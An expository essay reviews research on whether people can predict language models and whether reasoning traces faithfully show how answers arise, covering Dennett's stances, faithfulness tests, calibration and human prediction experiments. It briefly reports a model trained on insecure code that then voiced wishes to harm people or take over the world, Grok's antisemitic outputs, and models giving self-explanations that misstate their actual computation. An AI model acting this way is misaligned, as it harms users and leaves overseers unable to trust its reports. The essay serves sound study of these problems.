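# Whether people can predict and understand the reasoning of language models, and whether reasoning traces help

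## How people predict one another, and what a reasoning trace is

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Anyone who relies on such a program forms expectations of it, for example that it will get a tax question right or recommend the cheaper of two flights. Many recent models also write out their working before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, reads much like a person thinking aloud, and it seems to show how the model reached its answer. Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and doctors have studied whether it does. They use a few concepts, the oldest of which concern how people predict one another.

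### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. If Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store, a friend who knows this can explain why he went out and predict that he will be at the store. Almost everyone past early childhood can do this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*. People also attribute mental states to things that have no mind. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed participants an animation of moving geometric shapes and asked what they had seen. Nearly all of them described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes.

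Wimmer and Perner introduced the standard test of the ability, the false-belief task, in 1983. In the best-known version, a child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the toy to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the toy. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the toy is there. Three-year-olds typically name the box, where they know the toy is. Children begin to pass at around four, when they can predict from Sally's belief instead of from the facts.

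Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a child could pass the Sally-Anne test without attributing any belief to Sally, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. They distinguish associative theory of mind, which maps cues to behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which involves understanding mental states as causes of behaviour. Someone may therefore predict another person's actions correctly while understanding little about what causes them.

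Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people predict one another. According to theory-theorists, people have a tacit folk theory of the mind, a set of rules that connect perception, belief, desire and action. One rule is that, other things being equal, people decide on the action they believe will get them what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of someone who wants a copy of *The New York Times* and believes that a shop called News & Booze sells it. An acquaintance who knows this infers that he will go to that shop. Simulation theorists think that people can make such predictions without the rules. On their account, a chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move imagines herself on the other side of the board, makes a decision using the opponent's beliefs and goals, and attributes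 that decision to the opponent. Stich and Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate from aerodynamic theory or run a simulation with a model of the aeroplane, just as a person can use their own mind as a model of someone else's.

The two accounts also predict different mistakes. A simulator starts from her own state of mind and adjusts for the differences she notices, which takes effort because she has to hold back her own preferences. Simulation theorists therefore predict egocentric errors, in which people attribute to others what they themselves would think or want. With a language model, simulation would lead people to expect the model to choose as they would (self-projection). The folk theory would instead lead them to expect it to behave as people do on average (anthropomorphic projection),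 though either expectation may happen to be right.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance (predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims), argued that simulating people also requires a theory. If he imagines that he is a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on what he knows of physics. Whether or not he was right about people, the example shows that one's own mind is little help as a model of something built quite differently.

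### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list through a long series of calculations based on the tokens around it. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. Finally, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text, so a 200-token reply takes 200 rounds.

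Developers train the model to do this on huge quantities of text, mostly from the internet, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions of the next token improve. They then train it to follow instructions and to give replies that human raters prefer. Engineers know every multiplication the finished system performs, but they usually cannot tell from these what procedure led to a given answer. Keller and Eisenmann describe this as the black-box problem.

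A reasoning model produces text in the same rounds, but its developers have trained it to generate intermediate tokens before the answer. These tokens become part of the model's input for everything it generates afterward, so it can build on a partial result or correct an earlier passage.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, the researchers used a template that called for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. They gave the model problems with checkable answers and applied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended on the format and on whether the final answer was correct, and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's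 accuracy on the 2024 problems of an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with more checking and more changes of approach, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read, and some of them mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1 model, Guo and colleagues added thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, and trained the model to keep to one language. Rewarding correct answers favours any text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not the text describes how the model reached the answer. R1's traces sound like a person thinking aloud partly because the developers selected examples that sounded that way.

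### Trace, summary and post-hoc explanation

Besides the answer, a user may see any of three texts that look alike but have different origins. Suppose someone asks whether 221 is prime, and the model correctly replies that it is not.

The raw trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model generates before it answers. If asked whether 221 is prime, a model might write: "221. Looks prime. Not even. Digits add to 5, so 3 is out. 7 × 31 is 217, no. 11 × 20 is 220, no. 13 × 17 = 221. So not prime."

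A trace summary is a shortened, rewritten version of that text, such as "I tested small divisors and found that 221 has two factors." This summary omits the false start at "looks prime."

A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after giving its answer, for instance because the user asked for one. A model might explain, "221 is not prime because it equals 13 × 17." This explanation is true even if the model found no factors before it answered and only reproduced from its training data the fact that 221 is not prime.

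Users of the large commercial models mostly get summaries of the reasoning, if they get any of it. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summary, and that many of the company's models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describe summaries as optional. Raw traces come from models that anyone can download and run, such as gpt-oss, for which OpenAI gives instructions in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

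Researchers, too, have often used post-hoc explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first recorded which option in a multiple-choice question a model rated most probable. They then prompted the model again to explain that option, and asked participants to judge from the explanation how likely the answer was to be correct. The explanation played no part in producing the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can change it, so findings about post-hoc explanations may not hold for traces, or the reverse.

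### Four abilities

People who say they understand a model may mean several things, and experimenters test at least four of them. The first is predicting whether the model will get a question right. The second is predicting what it will choose when there may be no right answer, such as which of two job applicants it will recommend. The third is knowing which parts of a reasoning trace affected the answer. The fourth is judging whether an answer is correct after seeing it.

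Suppose a bookkeeper has put several hundred invoices through a model and learned that it assigns about nineteen in twenty to the right account, but does worse with foreign suppliers. She can predict its success well, but may be unable to say which of today's twenty invoices is wrong. A colleague who knows the tax rules finds the error in five minutes, although he has never used the model and could not have guessed how well it would do. Neither of them needs to know which sentences of the model's reasoning trace, if any, affected the result.

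Knowing that is harder than it looks, because influential and idle sentences can read almost the same. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence of single steps. They cut a trace off just before a step, let the model continue many times from there, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They did the same from just after the step. The change in that proportion is what they call the step's advantage:

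advantage = Q − V

where V is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, and Q is the probability once the text includes the step as well. In one trace, on a competition geometry problem, two sentences each raised the possibility of a mistake, one in the problem setup and the other in the coordinates of a point A. The sentence about the setup had an advantage of zero. The sentence about point A, which uncovered a sign error, raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. A reader could follow both sentences, verify the final answer, and have no means of telling that only one of them had mattered.

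Du and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, but they also asked language models to find the influential steps in many traces. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Because the judges were models, the result is only suggestive about human readers.

### Faithfulness, calibration and discrimination

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or explanation reports what determined the answer. It differs from counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to related, changed questions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness by how the prompt P influences the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the trace C (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer directly (P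 → A), and the trace may be plausible and even agree with the answer without representing the computation behind it. This direct route is always available because the model still has the prompt in its input when it computes the answer.

Suppose a model is asked to add 3 and 4, then double the result. Its trace contains "3 + 4 = 7" and its answer is 14, so every step is correct and consistent with the next. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) treats such consistency as a weak form of faithfulness, since the model may have doubled the 7, or it may have computed 14 directly from the question and written the 7 without using it. To test for the stronger form, an experimenter intervenes by changing the trace to "3 + 4 = 8" and letting the model finish. If the answer becomes 16, it came from the trace. If it stays at 14, the model either bypassed the trace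 or corrected the mistake along the way, and the experimenter has to find out which.

The same point can be stated in terms of information. I(P; A | C) is the information that the prompt P still gives about the answer A once the trace C is known. When it is close to zero, the trace is sufficient, meaning that it contains almost everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. The trace may still be unnecessary if the model answered from the prompt.

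Calibration is how closely a person's or model's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. With perfect calibration, 70% of the answers given a confidence of 70% are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows that confidence can be calibrated without discriminating. If 60% of answers are right, a constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and three people say how confident they are in each answer.

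| Person | Confidence | Average | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% in all ten | 60% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% in the six right answers, 80% in the four wrong ones | 86% | No | 1.00 |
| Cleo | 80% in five answers, of which four are right; 40% in the other five, of which two are right | 60% | Yes | 0.71 |

AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Ada knows how often the model is right overall but can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. Ben trusts the model far too much, but a cutoff at 85% confidence would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. Cleo is in between. If she rejects the five answers she doubts, the error rate among the rest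 falls from 40% to 20%, but she also rejects two of the six right answers.

Cleo's position is realistic for models' own confidence scores. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, these scores mostly reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation with well-calibrated scores and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

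## Arguments about whether a language model can be understood as a person is

Attributing beliefs and aims to a thing is one way to predict what it will do. Dennett described two others, the physical stance and the design stance. Much of the disagreement about language models is about which of the three suits them.

### Dennett's three stances

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. This is how we know that an alarm clock will fall if it slides off the table. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing works as its makers intended. She expects an alarm set for seven to ring at seven, without needing to know whether the clock contains springs or a chip. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what beliefs the thing ought to have in its situation and what it ought to want, then expects it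 to act accordingly.

Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Its human opponent can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, despite being unable to follow its circuits and probably never having seen its program. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way, so a machine can have beliefs even if its insides don't resemble a human mind.

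Suppose someone asks a chatbot "What is 3 + 5?" and then, in a new conversation, "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" An observer taking the physical stance would work through the model's calculations for each wording. This would give the exact probability of every reply, but it amounts to running the model twice. An observer taking the design stance would reason that developers trained the model to continue text and to give replies that people prefer. Both answers should then be right, because the sum is common in the training text. They could still differ if the training text mostly uses the second form for trick questions. An observer taking the intentional stance would reason that anyone who believes that 3 + 5 is 8, and wants to help, will say "8" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

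Unlike a clock's design, a language model's may be too complex for people to use in predicting its behavior. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody can construct a usable theory of a large neural network, such as a language model. He compares it to a multiplication program that consists of a huge table of unexplained facts. If the program passes 120 tests, they show only that it is right in those 120 cases. Testing an ordinary calculator confirms a simple theory of how it works, which also covers the untested cases. A theory of a large network would be a list of billions of connection strengths, and the only way to get a prediction from it would be to run the network.

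Worden's conclusion is too strong where a tester can draw cases at random from those the system will meet in use. A program that fails on at least 1% of such cases has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, so passing them all is good evidence of a low failure rate, however the program works internally. But the tester still won't know which cases will fail, and the evidence no longer applies when users start asking a different kind of question. Predicting beyond the tested cases requires some theory of the system, and people who lack a theory of its design can fall back on the intentional stance.

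### The case for treating a model as a character

The case for the intentional stance starts from the fact that people wrote most of the training text. A program that predicts how a story continues needs some representation of what the people in it believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a passage about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the text that a Claude model produced, David gives her a lukewarm reference. The paper argues that the model had to represent what each of them knew and wanted in order to produce that ending.

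Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They argue that a model learns to produce many different characters in its initial training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine the model's replies to users. They therefore recommend attributing beliefs and aims to the Assistant, even if it would be a mistake to attribute them to the network that generates it. Similarly, a reader can discuss Emma Woodhouse's motives without thinking that the novel itself has motives.

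In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggested describing a chatbot as playing a part, and used the game of twenty questions to show how this differs from being a person. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot need not have picked one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that a model keeps many possible characters open and that the conversation narrows them down. This supports only the expectation that a reply will suit some character consistent with the conversation so far.

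People can get to know a model as they would a person only if training also fixes on one character and that character's traits carry over to new situations. Marks and colleagues cite experiments on whether traits carry over. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. This makes more sense if the training made the model's output resemble that of a malicious character than if it changed only the model's coding habits, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the broader change did not occur, which fits this explanation because a person who writes insecure code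 on request is only following instructions.

In an experiment of their own, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem of a kind the model tends to choose, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The text broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model typically gave the two results about equal probability across 50 versions of the test. The coin flip's result belonged to the user's part of the dialogue, so the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

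The evidence that the character is stable is weaker. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the source of models' character traits as poorly understood, and calls the company's efforts to shape them "more of an art than a science". It gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a brief period sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that emotional conversations could move a model away from its usual character. People act out of character too, but a single conversation rarely changes someone's personality.

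Friendly, human-sounding replies are also poor evidence for the account, because developers train for them. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the same idea, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to chat conversationally and respond warmly. Human-like behavior that nobody trained for is more informative. For example, a Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The customer would have been wrong to act on this, but Marks and colleagues take it as a sign that the model draws on human characters from its training text.

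Marks and colleagues describe a strange case in which someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" The model worked through the sum in its trace and concluded that the statement was correct, but then began its answer with "No", reversed itself, and apologised for the confusion. They suggest that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and one who is knowledgeable. They compare it to an actor with contradictory stage directions. They attribute other inhuman mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the limits of the network, just as a character in a novel may get a fact wrong because the novelist did.

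These explanations may be right, but they reduce what the account can predict. If the character's intentions are human but their execution depends on the network, then nobody can predict from the character alone which sums the model will get wrong. Marks and colleagues accept this limit and say they are unsure how complete their account is. The account may also become impossible to refute, since they can explain almost any odd behaviour as poor execution once they have seen it. To avoid this, they would have to state in advance where execution will fail.

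### The case against reading a model as a person

Critics of the intentional stance argue that similar words can come from quite different processes. When a person working on a problem writes "aha", she has usually just noticed something. Guo and colleagues reported an "aha moment" in the traces of DeepSeek's model as one of its most impressive behaviours. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change in this way, and that its calculation after producing the word differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input.

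This objection is too strong as stated. A few added tokens can matter a great deal, as one sentence did in the geometry trace that Du and colleagues examined. The calculations that produced an "aha" might also have detected an error before the word appeared. But a weaker version of the objection holds. An "aha" is not evidence of whether anything has changed in the model's calculations, because people tend to write the word at certain points in a solution, and a model trained on their writing will tend to produce it at similar points either way.

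Kambhampati and colleagues have better evidence from experiments with mazes. Nobody can check a commercial model's reasoning line by line, because it is pages of loose English. So they trained small models to find paths through mazes, using traces from A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. These traces follow formal rules, so a program could check whether a model's trace led to the path it gave. The validity of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the path, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

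*Beyond Semantics* (2025) then trained other models on swapped traces, so that each maze came with the trace for a different maze. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, and fell only when the training data mixed the two. The models apparently benefited from a consistent pattern, even when its content was irrelevant to the problem. The paper concludes that intermediate tokens help a model's performance but have no meaning for the end user, though it allows that specialists may still find out what they do inside the model.

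That conclusion depends on whether large models resemble the small ones. The maze results show that a trace can help without being meaningful, but a large model trained on human explanations may still use what its trace states. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but they think this may be accidental and that users should not rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer.

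Kambhampati and colleagues also dispute that a longer trace means more thought. Guo and colleagues had treated the growing length of R1-Zero's traces as a sign that it was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the training method spread the reward for a correct answer evenly over all the tokens before it, which by itself favours longer traces. One of their own models, trained on complicated mazes, failed on mazes without walls, where a person would just draw a line from start to goal. It often produced an extremely long trace, in many cases continuing until it reached its length limit.

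Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace presents one step after another, whereas a network carries out many calculations at once. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may retrieve the answer as a memorised fact, recognise 24 as a multiple of 8 and compute the division, all in parallel. A trace that describes long division leaves most of this out, and may describe something that did not happen. The paper also cites a study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

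In the addition example, the model gave its description after answering, so the description is a post-hoc explanation, not a trace. The argument from parallel calculation is also much stronger for easy problems than for hard ones. A model can do 24 ÷ 3 in a single round, without using anything it has written. In a long proof, later rounds may depend on results that exist only in the text, in which case the trace is part of the calculation. This possibility, which Barez and colleagues discuss, is a reason to judge faithfulness task by task.

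On one account, a trace is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and it discloses all the relevant causes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute the demand for full disclosure and argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that affected the answer. A model does many calculations in parallel, so describing them in a line of prose means leaving some out. Zaman and Srivastava regard such a trace as incomplete rather than unfaithful.

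How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An accountant checking a sum loses nothing if the trace leaves out a lookup table, but an applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her learns very little if it leaves out the effect of her surname. Barez and colleagues do not demand a description of every internal step either, so the two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

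Barez and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating chains of thought as a way of making a model interpretable. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did this. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (17 of 27).

Another argument against the intentional stance is that a model's skills may not go together the way a person's do. Anyone who can multiply large numbers can count the letters in a word, because people have similar brains and learn things in roughly the same order. A model does not have a similar brain or learn things in that order. It also receives text as tokens, so its input does not directly show how many r's are in "strawberry", and models have been known to get this number wrong. Marks and colleagues add that models sometimes give bizarre answers to well-known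 riddles when a detail is changed.

Examples like these show that a question's difficulty for people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model, but measuring how imperfect requires a comparison across many ordinary questions. People remember and share absurd failures, and overlook it when a model fails a question that people also find hard. Particular failures may also disappear when developers release a new model.

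### People are opaque too

Much of this case also applies to people. Brains also do many things at once, and people can't read each other's neurons. People's accounts of their own reasons are often wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, which favoured an answer because of its place in a list but gave other reasons for choosing it.

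Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices by relying on shared ideas about what usually causes such choices, rather than by observing the cause in themselves. In several of their studies, outsiders who only imagined the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. If so, a plausible reason is weak evidence about what happened in a person's mind. It may be even weaker evidence about a model, which has learned from a vast amount of text how people justify things. However, the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so the closest parallel is with a model's post-hoc explanations.

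People also overestimate how well they understand each other. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments with about 400 online participants each. The participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist diagnosing arthritis from scans. Half of them read about an algorithm doing the job instead. They all rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), but some had to explain the process in detail first. Psychologists use this method to expose an illusion of understanding, since people who try to explain something tend to discover how little they know. The table shows the average ratings.

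| Decision | Human, rated at once | Human, explained first | Algorithm, rated at once | Algorithm, explained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants who rated their understanding immediately claimed to understand the judge much better than the algorithm, by 1.39 points. Among those who had to explain first, the difference was 0.19 points. Explaining first also reduced the difference for the radiologist and the recruiter, though participants still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.80 points higher than that of the algorithm.

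Bonezzi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to self-projection. In a further experiment with 400 participants, they told some that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and others that people find it very difficult. This changed how well participants thought they would understand their own judgement. After trying to explain the judge's decision, the "easy" group lowered their rating of how well they understood it by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 in the "difficult" group. The manipulation made no significant difference to the drop for the algorithm. Participants' ratings of how well they would understand their own judgement also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than for the algorithm (0.48).

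Another experiment made the human decision-maker seem less familiar. When participants first described how they differed from a radiologist, their ratings dropped by 0.36 points after explaining, instead of 1.06. Describing how they differed from an algorithm did not significantly change the drop.

All these ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and none of the experiments tested whether participants could predict a decision. Unlike users of today's chatbots, participants could not talk to the algorithms and saw none of their reasoning. If perceived similarity encourages self-projection, a program that writes "let me think" may produce more of the illusion than these algorithms did. This is an extrapolation from the results, but if it is right, reasoning traces would make models feel more familiar without making them better understood.

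Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether society holds algorithms to unreasonably high standards. Legislators have given people a right to know how an algorithm reached a decision about them, but seldom a similar right when a human decides, even though algorithms are often more accurate. This is a fair objection to rejecting a model merely because its workings are obscure. For example, a hospital that employs radiologists without understanding how they recognise a tumour can't consistently demand a complete explanation of how software does it.

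But the comparison does not make a model's explanations more reliable. If people often misreport their reasons, that is a reason to doubt their explanations too. People trust a radiologist mainly because she has passed examinations, colleagues know her record, and she can lose her licence, rather than because of how she explains her thinking. Her mistakes also tend to be ones that other doctors have made and know to look for. Before relying on a model as much, a hospital would need comparable evidence about the model's record and typical mistakes.

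### Where the two cases predict different things

Both sides can describe the same transcript in their own terms, but they predict different results when someone changes the question, the setting or the trace.

| Test | If the model can be understood as a person is | If the likeness is mainly in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the same fact in two wordings | The answers agree, or differ for a reason that would also sway a person | The answers vary with details that a person would ignore |
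| Set easier versions of problems it has solved | It solves nearly all of them | It fails on some that people find trivial |
| Use its choices in one setting to predict those in another | The same preferences appear in both | The preferences change with the format or the preceding conversation |
| Change a step on which the answer seems to rest | The answer changes to match | The answer often stays the same |
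| Show people an explanation, then ask them to predict answers to related questions | They predict better than people who have not seen it | They predict no better, but may feel more confident |

A model could behave like a person in some of these tests and not in others. The persona account makes its clearest predictions about preferences, and very few about which problems a model can solve. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether a model treats its trace as the Assistant's thinking or only as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's reply. If it is only a calculation, someone could know the character well enough to predict most of its choices and still be misled by its traces. Kambhampati and colleagues could accept that a model has stable and quite human preferences, since they object to what people read into the text a model writes before its answer.

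## Experiments in which people predict a model's successes and choices

People who use a language model have to guess which questions it will get right to decide which ones to give it. If they let it make purchases or donations for them, they also have to guess what it will choose. Researchers have measured both kinds of guess, often by paying participants for accurate predictions. The participants saw questions, answers or finished diagrams but no reasoning traces, so these experiments measure how well people predict models without them.

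### Generalizing from one answer to another

A teacher who sees a pupil solve a quadratic equation will expect him to manage fractions too, but won't conclude anything about his French. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people draw such conclusions about language models. Suppose someone has seen a model, f, answer a question, x′. Her belief that it will answer another question, x, correctly is

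b(x | x′, f)

and Vafa and colleagues call this the human generalization function.

In one online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used collections of test questions, which cover subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and used more of those in later rounds. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

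People generalized in fairly regular ways. Given the text of two new questions and whether the model had got the first one right, BERT predicted which pairs would change people's beliefs with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. Mistakes also mattered more than successes, with BERT estimating the average probability of a change in belief at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

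Models did not always match these expectations. In one problem, several players on a soccer team swapped positions, and Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out which position Claire was then playing. Participants who saw a correct answer to this problem became more confident that the model would solve a nearly identical one about Alice, but Llama 2 got that one wrong.

Such misjudgements can make a better model less useful. A standard test uses a fixed set of questions, but in ordinary use people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think of the model. The accuracy they experience is

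accuracy = Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

where h(x | f) is the share of their questions that are x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who discovers the limits of the weaker model gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. She sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it all three kinds. If she asks equally many of each, a third of its answers are wrong, although it is at least as good as the other model on every single question.

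To find out whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with people's expectations, using a score that can give extra weight to wrong answers:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 represents someone who uses a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 represents someone who wants to be 99% sure. With scores rescaled so that the maximum was 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for the first user (0.569) and the worst for the second (0.379). The researchers concluded that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

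The evidence for GPT-4's last place is thin. With α at 99, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the order may be due to chance. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, and nobody in the study decided what to use a model for. A more cautious reading is that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than much weaker models, but its mistakes were no easier to foresee. At this α, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. That doubt was about as low for GPT-4 as for the much weaker models.

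### Projecting human difficulty

Vafa and colleagues described how beliefs change without saying why. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed an explanation, which is that people judge a model by what would be difficult for a person. Examiners assume that a pupil's chance of solving a problem depends on his ability and on how hard the problem is. Failing an easy problem is then strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. People who apply this reasoning to a model also need to know what is hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that they fill the gap from the human case:

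perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the model

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, people assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for the model.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong. This ranged from 0% to 92%. They gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which answered 82% correctly and did about as well on the problems people found hardest as on the easiest.

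A group of 911 participants then predicted ChatGPT's performance, and another 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Everyone first tried to solve ten problems, then estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its actual success rate was roughly the same across all the problems.

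Estimates for ChatGPT fell by 3.2 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, compared with 6.5 points for a person. The smaller drop could mean that people only partly projected their own difficulties onto the model, or that they thought it was better at mathematics in general. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their estimates for people fell by 3.5 points, nearly the same as the drop for ChatGPT. This suggests that much of the difference came from a higher opinion of the model's ability.

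Participants next learned whether ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved one more problem, and revised their estimate for a different, hard one. As expected, they raised their estimates more when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one, and lowered them more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Neither reaction was justified for ChatGPT, because how hard a problem was for people was unrelated to whether the model could solve it.

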